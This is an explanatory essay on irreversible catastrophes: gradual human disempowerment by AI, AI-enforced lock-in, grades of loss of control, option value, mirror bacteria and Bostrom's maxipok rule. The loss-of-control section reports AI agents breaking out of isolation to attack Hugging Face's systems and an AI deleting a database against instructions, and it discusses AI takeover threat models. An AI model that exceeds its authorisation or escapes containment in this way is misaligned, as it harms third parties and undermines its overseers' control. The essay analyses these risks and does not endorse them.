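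| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so those that ruin their hosts tend to die out | AI systems can spread harmful ideas that no longer need human hosts |

Competition pushes firms and governments to hand decisions to AI. A firm that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human planners may fall behind its rivals. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages would not be a reliable sign of safety.

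Disempowerment can be relative, in which people stay rich but lose influence, or absolute, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment. Suppose people spend all their income, which starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year, while spending directed by AI systems starts at 10 and grows by 20% a year (both rates are invented). After 30 years, people spend 181 and AI systems direct 2,374. People's income has risen by 81%, but their share of all spending has fallen from 91% to 7%. If the supply of land is fixed and its price rises in line with total spending, land costs 23 times as much as it did at the start, and people can afford 92% less of it.

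Governments could tax the AI economy and distribute the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would leave people dependent on a state over which they no longer have economic leverage. They compare this to rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue rather than taxes and can therefore ignore their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments must pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. The paper overstates the harm when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. The comparison is better evidence that people can lose political influence than that they would lose their livelihoods.

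No one has identified the point at which reversal would become impossible, and Kulveit and colleagues list this as a question for research. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to machines does not by itself make the loss of control permanent, because people may keep the right to take the decisions back, institutions able to do so, and a replacement for the machines. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic means of restoring human influence remains. Reversal would probably become politically impossible first. A parliament might still have the power to order the machines switched off long after its members had stopped daring to, because hospitals and the food supply depended on them.

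This pathway usually ends in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly lead to extinction too, because people need many resources and might no longer be able to pay for or defend them. They quote a more definite forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He thought the last deaths would most likely come between 2040 and 2050. This is a personal estimate, and the claim that poverty would lead to the death of every group still needs an argument. For everyone to die this way, the AI economy would have to spread over nearly all usable land, with no government or AI system protecting the people on it.

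### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh describes another gradual route in her accumulative hypothesis, under which AI causes many lesser harms that weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. In her example, set in 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society could manage any one of these problems, but together they leave it unable to absorb a shock it would once have survived.

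Partial recoveries along the way may make the decline hard to recognise. Until the shock comes, people could still repair the power grid or rebuild trust in the news. Whether they could recover afterwards is the same question as for any other collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario adds little evidence on that question, but it does offer a reason why several defences might fail at once.

### Would people let it happen?

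Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition, with feedback loops that only make things worse. He expects negative feedback too, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. The future might branch or reverse, and fear of advanced AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

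Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that firms would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI-assisted police could stop protests before they had any effect. They do not treat the outcome as inevitable, because they say people can still intervene. Jedlička's objection weakens the claim that present incentives would lead all the way to permanent disempowerment. But resistance can fail, and a conflict might speed up disempowerment if both sides gave AI more power in order to win.

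*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of corporation to make AI agents legally accountable, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute wealth. This is a good argument as long as votes decide what the state does. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections would continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws, explain them and carry them out.

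People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' descendants did not starve, so the example is evidence only for a loss of influence. Ownership would give no protection if AI systems ignored it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that a capable enough AI could disregard property rights and set human incomes at zero, and therefore analyses its policies on the assumption that no takeover happens.

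### Institutions enforced by AI

In the third mechanism, AI does what its owners intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in their report on lock-in that AI could preserve an institution's values for an extremely long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill condenses the argument into four steps, using the hypothetical case of a dominant government that wants to preserve a constitution.

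1. **Align.** It builds an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. **Empower.** It puts the AI in charge of the country, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to defer to the AI in disputes.
3. **Store.** It keeps copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places.
4. **Reload.** It regularly runs the original AI to check that later versions, which go on learning, still have the same goal.

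These steps remove two of the usual causes of political change, the death of enforcers and their drift away from the founders' intentions. If each of ten copies had an independent 10% chance of being destroyed by a disaster in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be 1 in 10 billion. But copying does not protect against a mistake in the first step. If the AI had misunderstood the constitution, every copy would contain the same misunderstanding, and the fourth step would only confirm that it had not changed.

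Single countries could do the same within their borders without a world government, and two rivals could bind themselves by a treaty that their AI systems enforced, if each could verify how the other's systems worked. A regime would not need to terrorise its people. MacAskill thinks the rulers of such a world could design most of its inhabitants, who would probably be AIs, to approve of them.

The population could no longer reverse the lock-in once enforcement stopped depending on human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. The rulers might still change course, unless they had built the AI to resist them too. MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" implies that the decisive moment could come earlier, when a regime first became secure enough to prepare the next stage of its security.

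This pathway leads more naturally to a permanent dystopia, or to the disempowerment of everyone outside the ruling group, than to extinction. An AI that enforced a constitution protecting human life would make extinction less likely. MacAskill subjectively estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, and he attributes most of that reduction to things other than extinction or an AI takeover.

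The first step requires developers to give an AI exactly the goal they want, whereas the case for an abrupt takeover assumes that they fail to do this, so the same system could not fit both. *Misalignment or misuse?* treats this as a dilemma, because solving the technical problem of alignment would make AI a more reliable tool for whoever controlled it. Progress on alignment might therefore reduce the risk from misaligned AI but increase the risk of misuse.

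There is also little evidence that any arrangement could last so long, as Karnofsky acknowledged in *Weak point in "most important century"*. MacAskill's steps address some of the doubts about death and succession, but nobody has tried them, even on a small scale. Readers who commented on *Here Are The Pathways* objected that concentrated power need not be bad if whoever holds it has good values. Its author agreed, and said that the aim was to prevent the worst cases. Even so, people who had locked in good values could not correct a mistake they later found in them.

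### Grades of loss of control

The term "loss of control" covers outcomes ranging from a program disobeying instructions to human extinction. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers uses it for the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves it for cases with no clear path to regaining control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research tried to clarify the term by reviewing 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 included enough detail about the outcome to estimate the harm.

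| Grade | Meaning | Example | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | An AI agent buys something when its user asked only for the cheapest option | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Severe harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and recovery is slow | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal harm that nobody can ever contain | Human extinction | 4 |

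Stix and colleagues set the boundary between the first grade, deviation, and the second at about $1.4 billion of damage, which they adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cost around $30 billion. They infer that the incidents known at the time, such as an AI that deleted a company's database against instructions, were deviations rather than loss of control.

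The grades depend on severity, which is how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard the harm is to stop. This is close to the distinction between harm and irreversibility. But Stix and colleagues could not measure persistence separately, so they used the same estimate of economic cost for both. Their graph therefore cannot show a small but permanent loss, or an enormous but brief one.

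Stix and colleagues also left out human disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain to put a price on. The strict grade covers a takeover that kills everyone, but the scheme has no clear place for a rich society that has permanently lost control. That omission is reasonable in a guide for officials who have to plan for emergencies, but it means that an absence of expensive incidents is no evidence against gradual disempowerment. They also warn that people can lose control without anyone being able to say when it happened.

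They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have enough capability, access and permission to cause a disaster, and only a trigger is missing, such as a system with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction. They consider it likely that society will reach this state unless it manages the pressures to deploy AI more widely, and argue that people would then have to keep any trigger from ever taking effect. Limiting what each system can access and do would help, whatever its goals.

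### Which rung?

The raters in the 2023 trap study placed technological autonomy in an early phase. Since then, developers have begun to rely on AI to build more AI. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the figure is a rough guide. But a rise that fast suggests the 2023 rating is out of date.

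In July 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorisation on a larger scale than in the 2025 examples. During an OpenAI security test, they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered its agents' likely role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It then moved to contain them, and their escape from their limits was not permanent.

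The aftermath is the best evidence so far that developers can still stop. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It also shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). These decisions delayed the company's work and probably lost it money, and no AI system prevented them.

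However, these decisions were voluntary, and most came after something had gone wrong. Competition could make them rarer. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under its revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic still suspended some higher-risk training that summer, but the policy change is a small example of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which a firm hesitates to hold back because its rivals may not.

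Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "capability-control gap" for the difference between what AI systems can do and people's ability to govern them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Neither capability nor control has an agreed unit of measurement, and a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety. The incidents of 2026 suggest that this margin was thinner than OpenAI had assumed, although the company's pauses suggest that some margin remained.

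None of the three mechanisms has become a committed outcome. An abrupt takeover has not begun, although some of its preconditions are developing. AI-enforced institutions of the kind MacAskill describes do not exist. Gradual disempowerment is the hardest to classify. Its first step is underway, since people are handing over work and some decisions to AI, but they still hold the offices, own the companies and know how to do most of the jobs.

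The pauses are weak evidence of how long that will last. OpenAI only had to stop its own work, but reversing gradual disempowerment would require many firms and governments to take back work from systems they had come to depend on. A fairer test would be whether a hospital or tax office could run for a month without AI, and whether anyone in charge would be willing to try.

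## The value of keeping options open

A hospital that keeps enough trained staff to work without AI pays for an option it may never use. Economists' theory of what such options are worth gives a reason to require a stronger justification for an irreversible step than for a reversible one with the same expected payoff. It also shows when that reason does not apply.

### Release or wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered natural areas that someone could develop now or later. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness in future. If more information about that value is coming, it can be better to wait, even when development looks worthwhile on average and waiting has a cost, because only someone who has preserved the land can still act on the new information. The economist Claude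 Henry reached the same result that year, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

An example with invented payoffs shows how this works. Releasing a new technology yields 10 at once. Later it yields another 20 with probability 0.8, or causes a permanent loss of 100 with probability 0.2. The expected payoff is

10 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = 6.

Anyone who acts whenever the expected payoff is positive will release the technology. But suppose people could first find out whether it is harmful. By waiting, they would forgo the initial 10 but release the technology only if it was harmless. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 = 16, compared with 6 for releasing it immediately.

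| Choice | Payoff if harmless (80%) | Payoff if harmful (20%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 30 | −90 | 6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 20 | −100 | −4 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Release now, but withdraw it before it does harm | 30 | 10 | 26 |

The last row describes a technology that people can recall. Its expected payoff would also be 6 if they never recalled it, but since they can, the best choice is to release it immediately. For the irreversible technology, immediate release would be better than waiting only if the immediate gain exceeded 20, whereas under the simple rule any gain above 4 would be enough.

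*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the firm expects to gain from the information it gets by waiting. In the example, deferring costs 10 and the information is worth 20, because it saves people from a 20% chance of losing 100.

The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this from a second measure, named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has preserved the option, while the Dixit–Pindyck measure is the net value of preserving it. Without new information, a person who had waited would never release the technology,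 because the later stage alone has an expected payoff of −4, so waiting would be worth 0. Learning raises that value to 16, so the quasi-option value is 16. The Dixit–Pindyck value, which is the net advantage of waiting over immediate release, is 10.

### When waiting is worth it

Delay has no such value unless people learn something from it. In the example they learn everything, but a real study might miss the danger. If a study detects a harmful technology with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, waiting for its result and then releasing the technology if it finds nothing is worth

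16 − 20 × (1 − *d*).

This is above 6 only if *d* is above 0.5, so a study that would miss more than half of the harmful technologies is not worth waiting for, at least with these payoffs.

For waiting to help, the option must also still exist later. A landowner who spares a forest does not preserve the choice of what to do with it if a neighbour's fire will destroy it next year anyway. Some information also comes only from trying something out. A government can test a new tax in one town and repeal it if it fails, but a trial release of an organism that spreads may itself be irreversible.

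The original result is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. When people can choose how much to develop, the prospect of learning does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a study from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

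### When delay is irreversible too

The main objection to this reasoning is that waiting can also close off options. A vaccine that arrives after an epidemic cannot save those who have died, and a careful AI developer that pauses may permanently lose its lead to a careless one. The OECD points out that a policy's financial costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible. Fishing boats are a common example because their owners cannot easily use them for anything else.

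Let *q* be the chance that waiting causes a permanent loss of 100. Waiting is then worth 16 − 100*q*, which exceeds 6 only if *q* is below 0.10. If the disaster would also wipe out the later gain of 20, the limit falls to about 0.086. Both limits are well below the 20% chance that releasing the technology causes the same loss, because people who wait also give up the first 10.

Small risks add up if the information is slow to arrive. With a 2% chance of the loss in each year of waiting, the total risk reaches 9.6% after five years and 11.4% after six. On these figures, it is worth waiting five years for an answer but not six.

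Permanent delay could itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's list of such catastrophes includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the technological abilities it could have had. A society that refused every step that risked irreversible harm might stagnate in this way without doing anything that looked reckless.

Postponing a technology for 20 years normally means losing only 20 years of its benefits. Anyone who calls such a delay an existential catastrophe has to explain why later generations could not end it. For example, a world government might enforce a ban forever, or another disaster might strike before people had the means to prevent it.

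### Precautionary principles

Environmental law deals with the same problem through precautionary principles, which vary greatly in strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference drafted a broader rule. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if the evidence of cause and effect is incomplete. It does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the precautions to be cost-effective.

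The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weaker kind of precautionary principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he calls it sensible to say that regulators need not wait for decisive evidence of harm. He objects to strong versions that would forbid any step that might be dangerous. Since every option usually carries some risk, such a rule would forbid all of them, including doing nothing. For instance, closing nuclear power stations prevents nuclear accidents, but if coal replaces them, more people die from polluted air. The rule seems to give an answer only to someone who ignores one of these risks.

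*Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, published by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, replies that the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. Its example is saving energy instead of drilling offshore oil wells, which avoids the risk of a disastrous spill and creates no comparable danger. That answer is fair in that case, but people can give it only after examining both sides, which a strong precautionary principle does not require.

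Under Sunstein's own proposal, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, people should be willing to pay a premium to keep the status quo and stay flexible while they acquire new information (*Irreparability as Irreversibility*, 2018). In the release example, the premium is the 10 that they forgo. The principle is more limited than the Wingspread rule because it justifies a delay only while the information is worth more than the benefits lost by waiting.

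How widely the principle applies depends on what counts as an irreversible loss. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) distinguishes the economists' idea of option value from the view in environmental ethics that some losses are different in kind from others. These ideas can lead to different conclusions. If a mining company knows exactly what damage it will do to a sacred mountain, waiting has no option value because there is nothing left to learn. Someone who thinks that money could never make up for the damage still has a reason to object to the mine.

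### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists have recently had to apply this kind of reasoning to mirror-image bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things could take either of two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Known life overwhelmingly uses one form of each, and a mirror-image bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

Biologists at first found the idea of mirror bacteria exciting. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, April 2026) describes a 2019 workshop where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists picked them as a project for the US National Science Foundation to fund. One participant, John Glass, recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there. Over the next few years, researchers who had begun to worry asked such specialists to find a flaw in the argument that mirror bacteria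 would be dangerous. By 2024, many of those involved in the workshop had changed their minds. They had learned a great deal without anyone taking the irreversible step of creating the bacteria, though mainly because nobody yet knew how.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 38 scientists (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argue that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that many natural predators might fail to control them. The bacteria could then spread through many ecosystems as an invasive species does. They cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The scientists write that even a less adaptable mirror bacterium could do "unprecedented and irreversible harm".

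Adamala and colleagues doubt that anyone could recall mirror bacteria once they were released. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy such measures across the whole living world. Laboratories have accidents, and built-in safeguards could fail or be deliberately defeated. The benefits look small, because chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without a living organism. Adamala and colleagues therefore advise that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

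To cause human extinction, the bacteria would have to kill even the most isolated groups, and this is not a prediction that they would. But if they persisted in soil and water, they would expose survivors repeatedly, unlike an epidemic that passes.

Most of the case against creating the bacteria does not depend on quasi-option value. If creating them had a value of 1 and the catastrophe a value of −100,000, a chance of catastrophe above 1 in 100,000 would rule it out, even if there were no later opportunity to create them. Option value explains the "unless" in the advice. Governments can lift a ban if reassuring evidence appears, but they could not recall the bacteria. Banning one kind of organism would also fall far short of permanent stagnation.

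It is less clear how much anyone can learn by waiting. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by members of the National University of Singapore, points out that some of the feared effects cannot be confirmed without creating the organism. Researchers can safely study how immune systems react to individual mirror-image molecules, as Adamala and colleagues suggest, and the results could make the danger look larger or smaller. If such studies never settled the matter, the case for restraint would rest on the size of the possible loss.

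### The dissent

Some scientists think the alarm is exaggerated. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist, told Ornes that among possible harms to humanity this one is "about position 382 on my list". Other critics note that immune systems already recognise some natural molecules that occur in both forms, so they might cope with mirror bacteria better than Adamala and colleagues fear. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* reports a study that found the bacteria might struggle to survive in the wild. Those who want a ban reply that the study lowers the estimated chance of a disaster but not its severity. That is true, but a ban would not be justified if the chance were low enough, so they need to say what evidence would satisfy them.

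The main published dissent is about when to impose limits. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, agrees that a ban on creating dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial. But Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that mirror life is far beyond present science, and that restricting basic research because of it would be premature. His group needed nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror-image protein. Researchers are already developing dozens of mirror-image molecules as possible drugs, and overly broad restrictions would delay them.

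He prefers adaptive governance, in which governments update the rules as knowledge grows. He proposes using the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from its components as a checkpoint. Making a mirror-image cell would be much harder, so in his view governments would still have time to act after that. In terms of the release example, he thinks the option to ban will stay open and people will know more when they use it.

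In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this approach. They see few reliable early warning signs and argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Zhu's checkpoint is meant to provide that warning, but it may be hard to tell when scientists have passed it. According to The Straits Times, University of Minnesota researchers reported in 2026 that they had built a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell is neither mirror life nor truly alive. Supporters and opponents of a ban could argue for years over whether it passes the checkpoint, and any treaty would also take years to negotiate.

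The two sides partly agree about the molecules, since Adamala and colleagues also want most of that research to continue. They disagree about how early in the development of a mirror organism to set a limit on research, because some work that could help create one might also yield medicines.

### Who has agreed to wait

Waiting keeps the option open only if everyone waits. If ten groups were able to create mirror bacteria and each had an independent 2% chance of doing so within a decade, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did. Kalra and colleagues therefore advise the United States to work with China and other scientific powers, to be open about its own research, and to commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others are trying.

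Several institutions moved in this direction in 2026. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low. It expects that making a mirror organism will take at least a decade, and it urged governments to agree on red lines well before then. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Some funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, refuse to fund research that leads to a mirror organism. Britain's public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

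The United States Government (2026) went further on 20 July with a policy that bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work will require new legislation. There is also no binding worldwide ban, and scientists and officials still had no agreed red line when they met in Singapore at the end of September to discuss another set of recommendations.

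## How the criteria rank risks

A ban on mirror organisms takes money and diplomats' time that governments could spend on other dangers, so they need a way to rank dangers. Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, which makes permanence decisive. Critics reply that much milder losses can be permanent too, and that extinction may be less final than it looks.

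### The argument for maxipok

Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially. The argument for it has five premises:

1. **Impartiality.** A good life counts equally, whoever lives it and whenever they live.
2. **Scale.** Far more people could live in the future than are alive now. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, which assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth.
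3. **Permanence.** An existential catastrophe destroys most of the future's value for good, while people recover from most other disasters.
4. **Expected value.** A tiny reduction in the probability of an enormous loss can be worth more than a large and certain benefit.
5. **Two kinds of future.** If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, its future will probably be close to the best possible.

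With 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 100 million saves 100 million lives on average.

Existential catastrophes differ from other disasters because their losses are assumed to be permanent. Suppose humanity has a billion years left, all equally valuable. A disaster that destroys 90% of each year's value for 1,000 years eliminates 900 years' worth of value. If the same loss is permanent, it eliminates 900 million years' worth, so a one-in-a-million chance of the permanent loss is as bad, in expectation, as a certain temporary loss. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that utilitarians who add up everyone's well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

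### Futures in between

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the fifth premise, which they call Dichotomy. The premise is that possible futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one extremely good, and that nothing people do can produce a future outside them. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories".

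Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid it. A catastrophe is worth zero. If an action changes these from *P*₁ and *K*₁ to *P*₂ and *K*₂, it gains

(*P*₂ − *P*₁)*K*₁ + *P*₂(*K*₂ − *K*₁).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the first term.

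MacAskill and Assadi imagine that small terrorist groups can kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule, making the future 5% worse at all later times. If the future is otherwise worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 and the lock-in subtracts 5, so the expected value falls from 99 to 95. By expected value, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk above 5%. Under Maxipok, it is the better choice even when the risk is 1%.

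The example depends on permanence as much as Bostrom's argument does. If people overthrew the government after 1,000 years and humanity had a million years left, the loss would be only 0.005%, and the world government would be well worth having.

There are several reasons to expect two clusters anyway. Bostrom suggested that civilisations that are good enough would gradually approach the best course. An economic argument also supports this expectation. People get less and less from each extra luxury, but may value each extra good deed about as much as the last. Suppose a woman values spending *x* on herself at 10 × ln *x* and spending *y* on good causes at 0.001 × *y*. She spends the first 10,000 on herself and the rest on good causes. If she has 20,000, she gives away half, and if she has a billion, 99.999%. In a very rich future, even a weak concern for morality could therefore determine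 how people use nearly all their resources.

But she might be wrong about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi mention people who spend the resources of the cosmos on endless temples to their favoured god. Some selfish desires, such as the wish to own as much as possible, are also never satisfied. And an immortal dictator could refuse to hear any argument that might change his mind.

Dichotomy might also hold if goodness had a low upper limit. A hundred billion happy, free people might already be nearly as good as any future could be, so most civilisations that survived could come close. But badness seems to have no matching limit. About 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach, and someone could fill them all with suffering. If that would be 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good, any chance of it above 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> would make humanity's survival bad on average.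 Anyone who accepted this reasoning would have a reason to favour extinction, so a low upper limit on goodness is a poor defence of maxipok.

A third possibility is that the best use of resources produces thousands of times more value than almost any other. A future devoted to anything else would then be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether the best use is that much better. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus. Neither finding is much evidence of what beings in the distant future could experience.

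Even if the best use of resources is far better than any other, different groups may control different resources. Suppose one group puts 40% of all resources to the best use, worth 1 per unit, and everyone else produces 0.001 per unit. The future is then worth about 40% of the maximum, so it falls in neither cluster. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, raising that group's share by one percentage point gains more than twice as much as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point.

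### Whether mild lock-ins matter

One reply to the article is that most harmful lock-ins would reduce the future to less than a tenth of its potential value. They would then be existential catastrophes, which people who follow maxipok already try to prevent. Suppose the future is worth 100, and a certain lock-in has an 80% chance of reducing that to 5 and a 20% chance of reducing it to 50. Preventing the lock-in gains 86 on average, and 76 of that comes from avoiding the more severe outcome. Maxipok then captures 88% of the benefit, which is good for a rule of thumb.

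The article contains an answer, since the future could have any fraction of its possible value if different groups divide resources between them. A half-and-half split and the 5% loss under the world government are exceptions even for people who think that most lock-ins are severe. But to show that maxipok is a poor rule, its critics have to show that people who used another rule would usually choose better, and exceptions alone don't show that.

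MacAskill and Assadi propose avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that happen. They suggest, for example, that governments review major treaties at set intervals or temporarily ban claims on territory in space. This is harder to agree on than preventing extinction, because rival governments can all oppose extinction while wanting very different things from the future.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the article, raised a problem for both rules. People may not know what reduces existential risk. Stopping AI development might make a disaster less likely, or might let a careless developer get ahead. Attempts to improve a lock-in face the same uncertainty and also require a view about which outcomes are better.

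### Who might replace humanity

Extinction ends the human species for good, but another species on Earth might build a civilisation, or aliens might settle this part of the universe. MacAskill gives the first better than even odds and the second about even odds, so the chance that neither happens and the region stays empty is at most about 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

In his essay for Forethought on persistent path-dependence, he infers that preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than people assume who ignore these replacements. The inference requires the replacement to be as good as human civilisation would have been. If it would be worth *v* times as much, preventing extinction keeps only

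1 − 0.75*v*

of its assumed value.

| Value of the replacement, compared with human civilisation | Share of the assumed value that remains |
|---|---|
| Worthless | 100% |
| Half as good | 62.5% |
| Equally good | 25% |
| One-third better | 0% |
| Twice as good | −50% |

Since nobody knows anything about these civilisations, one could argue that their expected value should equal ours. This assumption is a choice about how to treat ignorance, and someone who thinks human values are unusually good or bad will choose a different row.

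The 75% figure also depends on the cause of extinction sparing most other mammals. If it killed them all and no intelligent species evolved later on Earth, only aliens could replace us, and the reduction would be about 50%. The calculation leaves out the hundreds of millions of years that a replacement might take to appear, a delay that matters little only if civilisations last much longer than that. It also omits the deaths of 8 billion people and gives no weight to the survival of humans in particular, so a parent who wants her grandchildren to live has no reason to accept the reduction.

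On MacAskill's figures, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains 0.25% of the value of humanity's future. If survival is already likely, making that future 1% better gains about four times as much. The comparison favours work on lock-in only if such improvements last and are reasonably easy to achieve.

### Effects that fade

Most changes people make fade over time. Suppose a reform makes society 1% better, but its effect shrinks by 1% each century. Over all of time, the reform adds as much value as one extra century would. If the effect lasted undiminished for a million years, it would add 100 centuries' worth. Even a 5% chance of it lasting that long would raise the expected gain to about six centuries.

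A sceptic could conclude that only extinction has permanent effects, which would support a narrower rule than maxipok. This rule, which MacAskill and Assadi call Max-PS, is to maximise the probability that civilisation of human origin survives. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on building a civilisation of human origin, so Max-PS would give little reason to prevent an AI takeover, the largest risk on Ord's list.

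Anyone who calls such a takeover bad in the long run must judge that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans. MacAskill sees no strong reason for someone willing to make that judgement to refuse to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

MacAskill also thinks the distribution of power could stop changing once people settle other stars. A star system might be much easier to defend than to attack because of the distances, and its owners could protect it with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever an invader wanted. Whoever arrived first might then keep it indefinitely. On Earth, such advantages have always been temporary because attackers found ways past castles and trenches. He thinks this pattern might end once people have invented everything they can, but nobody knows whether the last invention would favour the defender.

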